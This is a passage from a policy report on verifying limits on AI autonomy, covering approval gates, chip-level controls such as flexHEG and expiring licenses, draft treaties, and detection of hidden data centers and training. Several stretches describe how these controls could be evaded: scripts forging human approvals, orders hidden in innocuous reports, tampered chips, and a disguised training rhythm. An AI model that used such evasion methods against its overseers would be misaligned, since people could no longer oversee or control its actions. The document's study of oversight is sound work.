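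Special devices would hash all traffic in and out of a group of chips. If the approval gate ran inside that group, the record should also show whether a signed approval arrived before the payment order went out. This would tie the model's text to the approval without relying on attestation. Cankaya has described the system, but nobody has built it, and several parts need development, including a device to remove hidden signals from network traffic. Leaks from the checking room are a particular worry because the room contains both the other side's computers and the model's weights.

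Cryptographic proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way for a provider to prove that an answer fits a particular model and hidden prompt without revealing either. Generating a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip, and checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second.

Song designed the method to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, so it tolerates small deviations. By default, almost half the tokens in every answer can break the rules. The limit can go down to a tenth, at 6.6 times the cost. Even that wouldn't protect the payment agent, because changing an account number would redirect the money and might affect only ten tokens out of a thousand.

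These checks cover only machines that produce hashes or reports. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* outlines a way to extend attestation to a whole data center, using tamper-evident cameras and controls on who enters. These measures would make it harder to hide an agent without approval gates elsewhere in the data center, but they wouldn't reveal a copy in a building that inspectors don't know about, which a later section covers.

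### Software updates and the approver's key

A rule that requires an attested gate would restrict far less than limits on computation, training or test scores. The company could use any model, whatever its size or training, and let it plan for any length of time, because only the payment needs human approval. An AI translator with no access to the bank account wouldn't need a gate.

Updates would be the biggest difficulty. If inspectors have to approve the hash of the entire system, they also have to approve every security patch. Mittelsteadt's hashes of weapon software would have the same problem. A company can avoid most of this by keeping the gate small and separate, so that inspectors only have to approve one program that rarely changes. But this leaves the agent unmeasured, so the scheme depends on the gate having no flaw that the agent could exploit.

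The gate also can't detect who is using the officer's key. The company could store the key on a server and have a script sign every draft. The attestation would be genuine and the recomputed text would match, even though no human had decided anything. A log like Omega's might reveal the script if it signed within milliseconds or never refused a draft, but a programmer could easily add a delay and a few refusals. If a real officer signs everything without reading it, the log may look the same as the script's, and the transfer of $1,125 will go through.

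## Limits built into AI chips

The approval gate in the payment example is software, so it works only while the company chooses to run it. Some researchers want to build limits into the chips instead, because an owner would find those much harder to remove. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function, built into a chip or attached to it, that reports or restricts how people use the chip.

AI chips are an attractive place to build in limits because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Governments could in principle add a function to nearly all new chips by persuading or compelling a handful of firms. The function would stay with each chip wherever it went, including buildings that inspectors never enter.

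Researchers and lawmakers have discussed seven main kinds:

| Mechanism | What it measures or refuses | Who holds the key | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | How quickly a chip answers a distant server | The chip itself, with its maker vouching for it | Place |
| Permitted connections | Refuses to exchange data with chips that aren't on a signed list | Whoever signs the list | Scale |
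| Bandwidth limit | Caps the data that can enter or leave a group of chips | Nobody, if it is a sealed physical device | Scale, mainly of training |
| Expiring license | Stops the chip after a set time or number of operations | The license issuer | Duration |
| Speed limit | Keeps the chip below a set number of FLOP/s | Whoever signs the chip's settings | Speed |
| Remote shut-off | Stops the chip on a signed order | Whoever can sign the order | Duration |
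| FlexHEG | Checks each program against rules that can change | Several parties jointly | All of these, and perhaps human approval |

### Location and permitted connections

To find out where a chip is, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy.

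Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. An owner who extracted it could copy it into a cheap device near the server, and the device would answer on time while the chip ran on another continent.

The method is also imprecise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so small delays in network equipment can distort the estimate. An inspector could tell which country a chip is in, but not whether it is in a command post or a nearby hospital. Even knowing the exact building would reveal little about autonomy, since an agent in an approved data center can send orders to a weapon anywhere.

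A list of permitted connections limits the size of chip clusters. Each chip stores the list signer's public key and connects only to chips on the list. If a list could name at most 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, no linked cluster could exceed Aguirre's speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

With a list of 128 chips, the largest cluster could run about 1,280 copies of the trillion-parameter model from earlier sections at 50 tokens a second. That is many agents, but far fewer than the million that Aguirre's cap allows. The copies could still coordinate with copies in other clusters by email, because the list controls the fast links between chips, not messages that pass through ordinary servers.

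### Limits on bandwidth between chips

Scher and Thiergart consider one kind of bandwidth limit especially promising. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to each other, but the group would have only a very slow connection to the outside. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the data center, and they expect that inspectors would never have to see any code.

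The limit relies on training having to send far more data than inference. When several groups train one model together, they have to keep exchanging their proposed changes to its parameters. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. The 1,280 agents together write 64,000 tokens a second, which is about 256 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token.

Suppose inspectors allow the group one megabyte per second. The agents' text fits easily within that limit, but one exchange for training would take 23 days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, but even if they cut the amount a thousandfold, each exchange would still take 33 minutes. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to keep improving, so the allowance might have to shrink over time.

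This is close to the opposite of what an autonomy cap needs. A 20-token order to fire takes up 80 bytes, so the slow link could carry 12,500 such orders every second. The trillion-parameter model fits on about a dozen chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and a model a tenth of that size fits on one or two. The limit would not hinder an army running a command agent. The army could also turn a planning model into an agent inside the group, since the short fine-tuning run that takes 52 chips one day would take 128 chips less than ten hours.

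The limit would also stop some harmless work. A high-definition video stream uses more than half a megabyte per second, so 128 expensive chips could process only one stream at a time. Hospitals analyzing scans or cities monitoring traffic would need an exemption.

### Licenses that expire

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed chips as a physicist, has promoted expiring licenses for AI chips. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) presented them mainly as a way to combat smuggling, because nobody would renew a stolen chip's license and the chip would stop working when it expired.

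The license is a short file with the chip's serial number, an allowance and the issuer's signature. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built in, runs until the allowance is gone, and then stops until it receives another file. It doesn't need an internet connection, since someone can bring the file on a memory stick. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back if the allowance is in hours, but only a counter if it is in operations.

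Even if a person had to renew such a license at regular intervals, a model could take thousands of actions between renewals without a human decision. If a chip's license lasts 24 hours and the model writes 50 tokens a second, it produces 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 million tokens between renewals. If each action takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and instructions, that is 4,320 actions, or one every 20 seconds. If the model wrote only 20-token orders to fire, it could issue 216,000 of them.

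A shorter interval reduces the number of actions, but somebody has to do the renewing. The last column below assumes a company with 10,000 chips whose staff spend nine seconds on each renewal, the same pace as the officer with 400 orders an hour:

| License lasts | Tokens between renewals | Actions between renewals | Staff renewing at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4,320,000 | 4,320 | 1 |
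| 1 hour | 180,000 | 180 | 25 |
| 10 minutes | 30,000 | 30 | 150 |
| 1 minute | 3,000 | 3 | 1,500 |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 1 | 4,500 |

Renewing every 20 seconds would give one renewal per action, which resembles the original rule, but the company would need 4,500 people on duty around the clock, however risky or harmless the chips' work was. Long training runs would be disrupted most, because they use all the chips together and one late renewal can stall the rest.

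The company could let one person renew the licenses for all 10,000 chips with a single file. Even a 20-second license would then take little work to renew, but nobody could claim that the person had considered 10,000 separate actions.

A license renewal also may not coincide with an action. An agent may think for two minutes and then give three orders in two seconds. The person with the license file sees a request for more computing time but doesn't know what the agent has just done or will do next. One chip can also serve about ten copies of this model at once, so the 24-hour license would cover about 43,000 actions. The license limits how long a system can run after everyone has stopped paying attention to it, which is useful against a runaway system or a stolen chip, but it is a very poor test of whether humans are making decisions.

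### Speed limits and remote shut-off

A speed limit would give supervisors more time. If the chip's signed settings limited the model to 5 tokens a second instead of 50, it would take one action every 200 seconds, or 432 a day, and an officer might be able to follow what it was doing.

However, the chip can limit operations but not tokens, and the number of operations per token depends on the model. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the trillion-parameter model generates 5 tokens a second and a model with 10 billion parameters generates 500. The limit would therefore encourage an army to use a small, fast model that probably has worse judgment. It would also slow harmless uses by the same factor, so a chatbot that answered in ten seconds would take 100.

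Remote shut-off is simpler. The chip stops when it receives an order signed with the right key, but an owner who wants to keep it running can unplug the network cable before the order arrives. A license that expires avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it gets a new one. However, an honest owner's chips also stop if an earthquake or a cyberattack blocks the renewal.

Both kinds of shut-off can end a forbidden use once someone has noticed it, but they provide no evidence that would help anyone notice it, and they also stop everything else running on the chip.

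### Connecting the chip to human approval

None of the six mechanisms can detect what a computation is for, because a chip performs arithmetic without any indication of its purpose. Twenty tokens of a menu and twenty tokens of an order to fire both take this model about 4 × 10¹³ operations of the same kind, so a counter on the chip would record the same number for both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar point about tamper-detecting power and bandwidth meters that inspectors could attach to existing chips. The meters could reliably measure energy use and traffic, but would reveal nothing about the computation itself.

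A rule on human approval therefore needs software that knows what an order is and who has approved it, and some way to make the chip insist on that software. The best-known design that could do this is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on Yoshua Bengio's website, describes four parts:

- A secure processor sits beside the AI chip and decides whether a computation complies with the current rules.
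- An *interlock* forces instructions to pass through the secure processor before the AI chip can load them. Other inputs include a protected clock, counters of the chip's activity and messages from other secure processors.
- A sealed enclosure detects tampering and permanently disables the chip. The memo suggests a fine wire mesh to sense an intrusion and a small charge of nanothermite, a substance that burns extremely hot, to destroy the chip.
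- A battery keeps the defenses working during shipping and power cuts. The charge might even be held back by an electric circuit, so that cutting the power would set it off.

The rules are software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. An update would take effect only if several parties signed it. The memo's examples of rules include a limit on the FLOP used in a training run, a ban on certain training methods, and a requirement to hold a current license for computations of a certain size. The memo also proposes encrypting a model's weights so that they work only on flexHEG devices, under specific rules.

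The memo's list doesn't include human approval, but these parts could enforce it roughly as follows:

1. Two states agree on a software package that contains an approval gate, and both sign a rule with the package's hash.
2. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only a flexHEG device running this package can decrypt them.
3. When the army starts the system, the secure processor compares the package with the signed hash. If they match, it lets the AI chip load the model.
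4. When the model drafts an order, the gate keeps it inside the enclosure until an officer's signature arrives.

If an engineer deleted the signature check, the hash would change and the model would no longer load. Remote attestation would reveal the change to anyone who requested a report. FlexHEG would prevent the altered system from running, even with no inspector watching.

The gate still has to recognize an order. If it holds back every output until someone signs, then someone has to sign each sentence of a translation. If it lets ordinary text through, the model could write a harmless-looking report that mentions a vehicle at a certain grid reference, and a short program on an unprotected computer could turn that into a command to fire. The gate could work well only if the weapon itself accepted nothing but signed orders, which brings back the problem of persuading an army to install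 a lock it doesn't fully control.

The secure processor also needs a rule for what else the chip may run. Anyone can download a capable model with unencrypted weights and build a scaffold without a gate, and the army can use that model if the processor allows every program that isn't specifically banned. If the processor allows only approved programs, every researcher and company with an AI chip has to wait for approval before running new code. A limit on FLOP is easier to enforce because the processor can apply it to a program it has no record of.

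### What chips do now, and what the law requires

By late 2026, location reporting was in commercial use. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool, which NVIDIA introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data center chips. It combines server data with communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can then prove their chips' identity and location in US Commerce Department audits.

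The tool reports where a chip is but doesn't restrict what the chip computes. Voltgrid News notes that it also can't show who is using a rented chip, and that NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement will start or which models it covers.

No US law required location reporting in early December, though Congress was close to passing one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, had just agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the act becoming law.

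*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March. That version counts software, hardware and even periodic visits by auditors as security mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could comply without adding any new function to a chip. The act also requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. It is meant to catch smuggled chips, and the quoted requirement doesn't cover what a chip computes or whether a human approves the result.

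Foster intends to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The license would be verified before the chip could connect. An earlier proposal of his would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. At the time, Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

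### How soon the rest could work

Estimates of what the more ambitious mechanisms would take to develop vary widely. The flexHEG memo, written in August 2024, aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if funders and engineers made a concerted effort. Three months later, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

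*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded the readiness of many such measures. Hardware location tracking, hardware restrictions, and ways to verify that new chips contain the right mechanisms all got "low", meaning they lacked even working prototypes. Controls on whole data centers, such as kill switches and bandwidth limits, got "high". Scher contributed to both the optimistic 2024 estimate and the low 2025 grades. The two are compatible, because a device that engineers could build in two years still doesn't exist if nobody has funded the work.

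The grade for location tracking now looks too low for commercial purposes, because NVIDIA's tool covers 100,000 chips. It may still be right for a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat could assign a laboratory to take chips apart. NVIDIA's customers have little reason to do that, since they mostly want to keep buying chips.

Much of the disagreement about feasibility is about whether chips can withstand physical attacks in a laboratory. Many of the components already exist, including security processors and tamper-sensing enclosures, so some experts expect quick results. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that chip companies usually design their security for less determined attackers and under pressure to release products quickly. They also consider physical defenses a less mature science than cryptography. Engineers can sometimes prove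 that a program is correct, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure can't be breached.

The memo's plan also left out how to secure the factories and shipping routes. If a state swapped the secure processor before the enclosure was sealed, it would not need to break in later. The memo expressed the hope that flexHEG would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. Eight months later, Aarne and Petrie expected an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of factories, data centers and relevant chips.

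### Tampering by states

A chip's owner keeps it for years in a private building and can practice breaking into as many spare chips as it can afford. Supporters reply that an enclosure only has to make breaking in cost more than the owner would gain. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would have to compromise a large number of chips to get around rules on AI development. They would also have national intelligence agencies conduct searches. They accept that some people will still obtain small amounts of unmonitored computing power, because the most powerful models need much more.

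This is a good defense of a limit on large training runs, because opening each box is slow and a cheater needs thousands of them. It protects an autonomy cap badly, since one command agent needs only about a dozen chips, or one or two if the model is small. A laboratory that destroyed 90% of the chips it opened would still have about a dozen usable chips after 120 attempts.

### Who can switch the chips off

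Whoever controls the licenses can shut down a country's AI. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged location tracking and remote shut-off in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The fear behind the allegation is reasonable whether or not the allegation was true, because an army that depended on daily licenses from abroad could lose its planning systems on the first day of a war.

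The usual answer is to divide the key, so that an update or license needs several signatures. This doesn't help much with only two rival states, because either can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign if both signatures are required, and each can license itself if one is enough. A larger group could require, say, three signatures out of five, but then each rival would worry about whose side the other three members would take.

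Aarne and Petrie suggest a better way to change the rules, in which a baseline set always stays in force, like a bill of rights. If the parties can't agree on an update, the chips revert to the baseline instead of stopping. This removes most of each party's power to shut down a rival's chips, even when the rival is cheating.

They also consider passing every computation through two secure processors, one from each bloc, inside nested enclosures made by both blocs. The device would lock if the processors disagreed. They guess this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost, which seems affordable. The design would protect each bloc against a secret back door in the other's processor. But a bloc could still lock the device by having its processor deliberately give a wrong answer, so each would have to trust the other not to use the safeguard as an off switch.

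### Older chips and reluctant companies

New functions don't reach chips that people already own. Even NVIDIA's signed location reports work only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. Supporters expect growth to solve much of this problem. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November, and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would make up 38% of capacity after one year and about 6% after three. For large training runs, 6% scattered among many owners may not matter much, but it would still be far more than an army needs for its agents.

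Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register and manage older AI chips, and think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. This exemption makes sense for a rule about frontier models, since monitoring every gaming computer would be intrusive and nearly useless. It works less well for an autonomy cap, because a good gaming card can run a small model, and small models are enough for some of the military decisions the cap is supposed to cover.

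Chip companies have resisted even the mildest of these measures. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that, according to Foster, NVIDIA's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, though they put nothing in writing.

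NVIDIA has since changed course publicly as well. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's wider compliance overhaul, which includes the new tracking requirement, is a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. Companies may accept location reports fairly easily, because the reports don't affect the product's performance and help them keep their export licenses. A chip that slows down, stops at midnight or contains a charge of nanothermite is a worse product, and buyers would look for chips without those features from another supplier.

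## Treaties that restrict computing capacity, and the capacity they cannot see

Inspectors who know where AI chips are can count and monitor them, even if the chips have no built-in limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty on this basis. The four researchers, all at MIRI, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. The draft limits the scale of training, the size of unmonitored chip clusters, and some kinds of research, but it doesn't cap autonomy.

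### What the draft limits

The training rules depend on computation:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and models near the frontier in August 2025 already exceeded it.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
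- Smaller runs need no permission.

The chip rules measure computing capacity in NVIDIA H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as the chips in earlier examples. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction.

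The limit of 16 follows from the training rules. At half their full speed and low numerical precision, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, and recomputation. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A government could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would surely draw conclusions from the veto, but it would have no new evidence to show others.

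The research rules cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

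### Why it leaves existing agents alone

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to restrict training instead of use because verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. In August 2025, they also thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much.

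They acknowledge that this reasoning will no longer hold once a model can substantially automate AI research. At that point, they write, governments will have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. That point now looks much closer, since OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. A treaty signed today might therefore need rules on use that the draft doesn't contain.

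As written, the draft would let an army do the following without exceeding any of its limits:

- The army could take one of the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, put it in a scaffold with no approval step, and let it send orders.
- It could give a trillion-parameter model agent skills with the short fine-tuning run described earlier. At 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, that run is less than a fifth of the size that needs approval.
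- It could run thousands of these agents in a declared data center while inspectors were in the building, because the inspectors would be looking for forbidden training.

The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centers, where an autonomy cap would matter most. One possible exemption from its training limits covers self-driving vehicles, which are meant to act without a human decision.

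The draft would forbid a new translation model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if a person checked every sentence it produced, unless officials granted an exemption. Scher and colleagues accept such restrictions because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Two armies that only wanted to keep officers in charge of their weapons would face the same restrictions and gain almost nothing from them.

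### Six layers of evidence

Whatever a treaty limits, inspectors have to check that declared chips do what their owners say and that nobody is using undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification that could do both:

1. Security features in the chips keep traces of what the chips have done.
2. Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips.
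3. Sensors such as power meters estimate how much the chips worked in total, so that inspectors can compare this with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

Any layer of verification, if complete, should be able to verify compliance by itself. Having several helps because they fail for largely separate reasons. A flaw in a chip's security doesn't affect a meter clamped to the power cable, and a failure in either doesn't prevent an engineer from reporting a violation.

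Suppose each of the six layers has only a 40% chance of exposing a given violation. If the layers are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching it.

If the violation happens in a building the inspectors don't know about, nobody will have installed taps or meters there, and nobody will be collecting the chips' records. That leaves the three layers that rely on people, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Even this figure is optimistic because the three layers aren't fully independent. A government can weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying together by staffing the building with a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing and interviews depend on the accomplices, and they limit their report to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They also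 expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests checking autonomy more directly by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Among other things, the inspectors could limit how long agents work alone. With this access, they could look up whether a scaffold's approval step was switched on, which no chip register would show.

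The AI Frontiers commentary argues that inspected companies would lose little secrecy, because rival states can already steal most of what the companies know. That may be true of AI companies, but it would not persuade an army to let a rival read the logs of its command posts. The commentary proposes using chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use to find projects outside the inspected companies.

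### Where detection breaks down

How small could a hidden project be before those methods stopped working? In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and divided the work of enforcing them into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape:** stopping chips in monitored facilities from breaking the rules.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities.
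- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

For each measure, they looked for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computing power below which it stops working. They expect the first two sub-problems to remain manageable even if a violation needs very little computing power. Inspectors monitor each known chip individually and can have the power cut if all else fails. New chips come from a few factories, which governments could watch or, in the worst case, halt. Hidden capacity would become undetectable first, because a smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building and could be confused with more of them.

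The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the MIRI draft's timetable for registering clusters. The power figures assume 1 kilowatt per chip.

| H100-class chips | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | Day 10 |
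| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
| Just over 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 8 | 8 kW | Nothing distinctive | 4 years | No requirement |

Satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-class chips. This figure comes from Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

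Electricity records have similar limits. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. A steady 100 kilowatts could be a supermarket's refrigerators. An inspector would also need the power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

The draft's timetable looks optimistic beside these figures because it relies largely on governments searching their own countries. The police can demand sales records, question technicians and enter buildings, so they have a fair chance of finding a company's 100 unregistered chips. A rival state that suspects the government itself of hiding chips can do none of this without that government's permission.

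Public research has located only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI found the facilities that hold about 3 million of an estimated 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85% aren't necessarily hidden. It also traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but that doesn't show which buildings the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers alone have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

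All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide one, outsiders can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The state might, for example, generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

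Some people have worried about data centers on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think the heat from an underwater data center would be hard to detect from above unless the water was shallow and calm. Construction would be easier to notice, because it requires large steel pressure vessels and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. They consider underground or disguised buildings on land more likely.

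The main obstacle to training underwater is repairs, because the chips have to work in sync. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many faults of this kind need a technician to unplug or clean something. If one server in a pod of independent agents fails, the others keep working. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and Teague and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of them failed. Those servers had no AI chips, but the 240 kilowatts supplied to Microsoft's pod would be enough for about 30 servers with eight H100s each.

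### Violations that shrink every year

The computing power needed for a violation is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 16 in just under six. The rate may have changed since 2024, and progress can come in jumps. The same research estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

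Chips are improving as well, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Together, the two trends would reduce the electricity needed for a given violation by a factor of 4.8 each year. A project that draws 10 megawatts today, just enough for a satellite to spot reliably, would draw about 2 megawatts next year and 90 kilowatts in three years, when it would fit in the container.

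This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research, which it does to keep the chip rules enforceable. Scher and colleagues argue that without the research restrictions, enforcement would require monitoring ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. But research is easier to hide than a data center, and a small team with ordinary equipment might find a more efficient method without anyone noticing.

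### Detecting training from a data center's power draw

A state might also hide forbidden training in a data center that inspectors know about by claiming that the chips are only answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a way to catch this with a power meter that the inspectors own.

Training on many chips has a rhythm. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. However, the training rhythm drifts when a slow or overheated chip holds up the others, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency can miss it. The method follows the rhythm as it moves:

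1. It takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It searches for the path through the pieces that collects the most strength, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies. The search uses the Viterbi algorithm, which sonar operators and astronomers have used to follow faint, drifting signals.
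4. It reports training if the path's score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of large training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter can be fairly simple because it only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

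With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent data center would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from a whole day and set the false-alarm rate for the entire run at 0.1%.

They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only effective one was to vary widely how much work the chips did in each step. The best version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. The irregular steps also made learning less efficient. In a trial, a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

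All the power readings were simulated. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements of real data centers, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real readings. The method also assumes that the chips train in step and that no large battery smooths out the load. Some harmless inference, such as running a model on a huge batch of test questions, also has a rhythm and might set off a false alarm. The results justify trying the method on a real data center, but they don't yet show how well it would work there.

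### Why an agent looks like a chatbot

Even a perfect detector of training would not show how autonomously a model is being used. The chips process a prompt in a short burst and then generate the answer one token at a time, whether the prompt comes from a person using a chatbot or a scaffold running an agent. The agent's tools usually run on an ordinary processor. A busy server also processes many requests together, so the same step may produce tokens for both an agent and a chatbot. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, inference consists of a constant load, irregular variation and random bursts, whatever the text is for.

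A meter might distinguish a building full of agents from one full of chatbots if nobody tried to disguise the traffic. Agents can work around the clock, while people chat less at night, and agents often read longer prompts. But the meter couldn't show whether anyone approved what the agents did, because an agent waiting nine seconds for an officer's signature leaves the same gap in activity as a user spending nine seconds reading an answer.

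The method would also miss the training that turns a model into an agent. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a normal data center always runs some background fine-tuning, which uses about 5% of the AI workload's peak power, and they set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for this. In a data center with 10,000 chips, the short fine-tuning run described earlier would use only a small part of that 5%.

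### An eight-chip server

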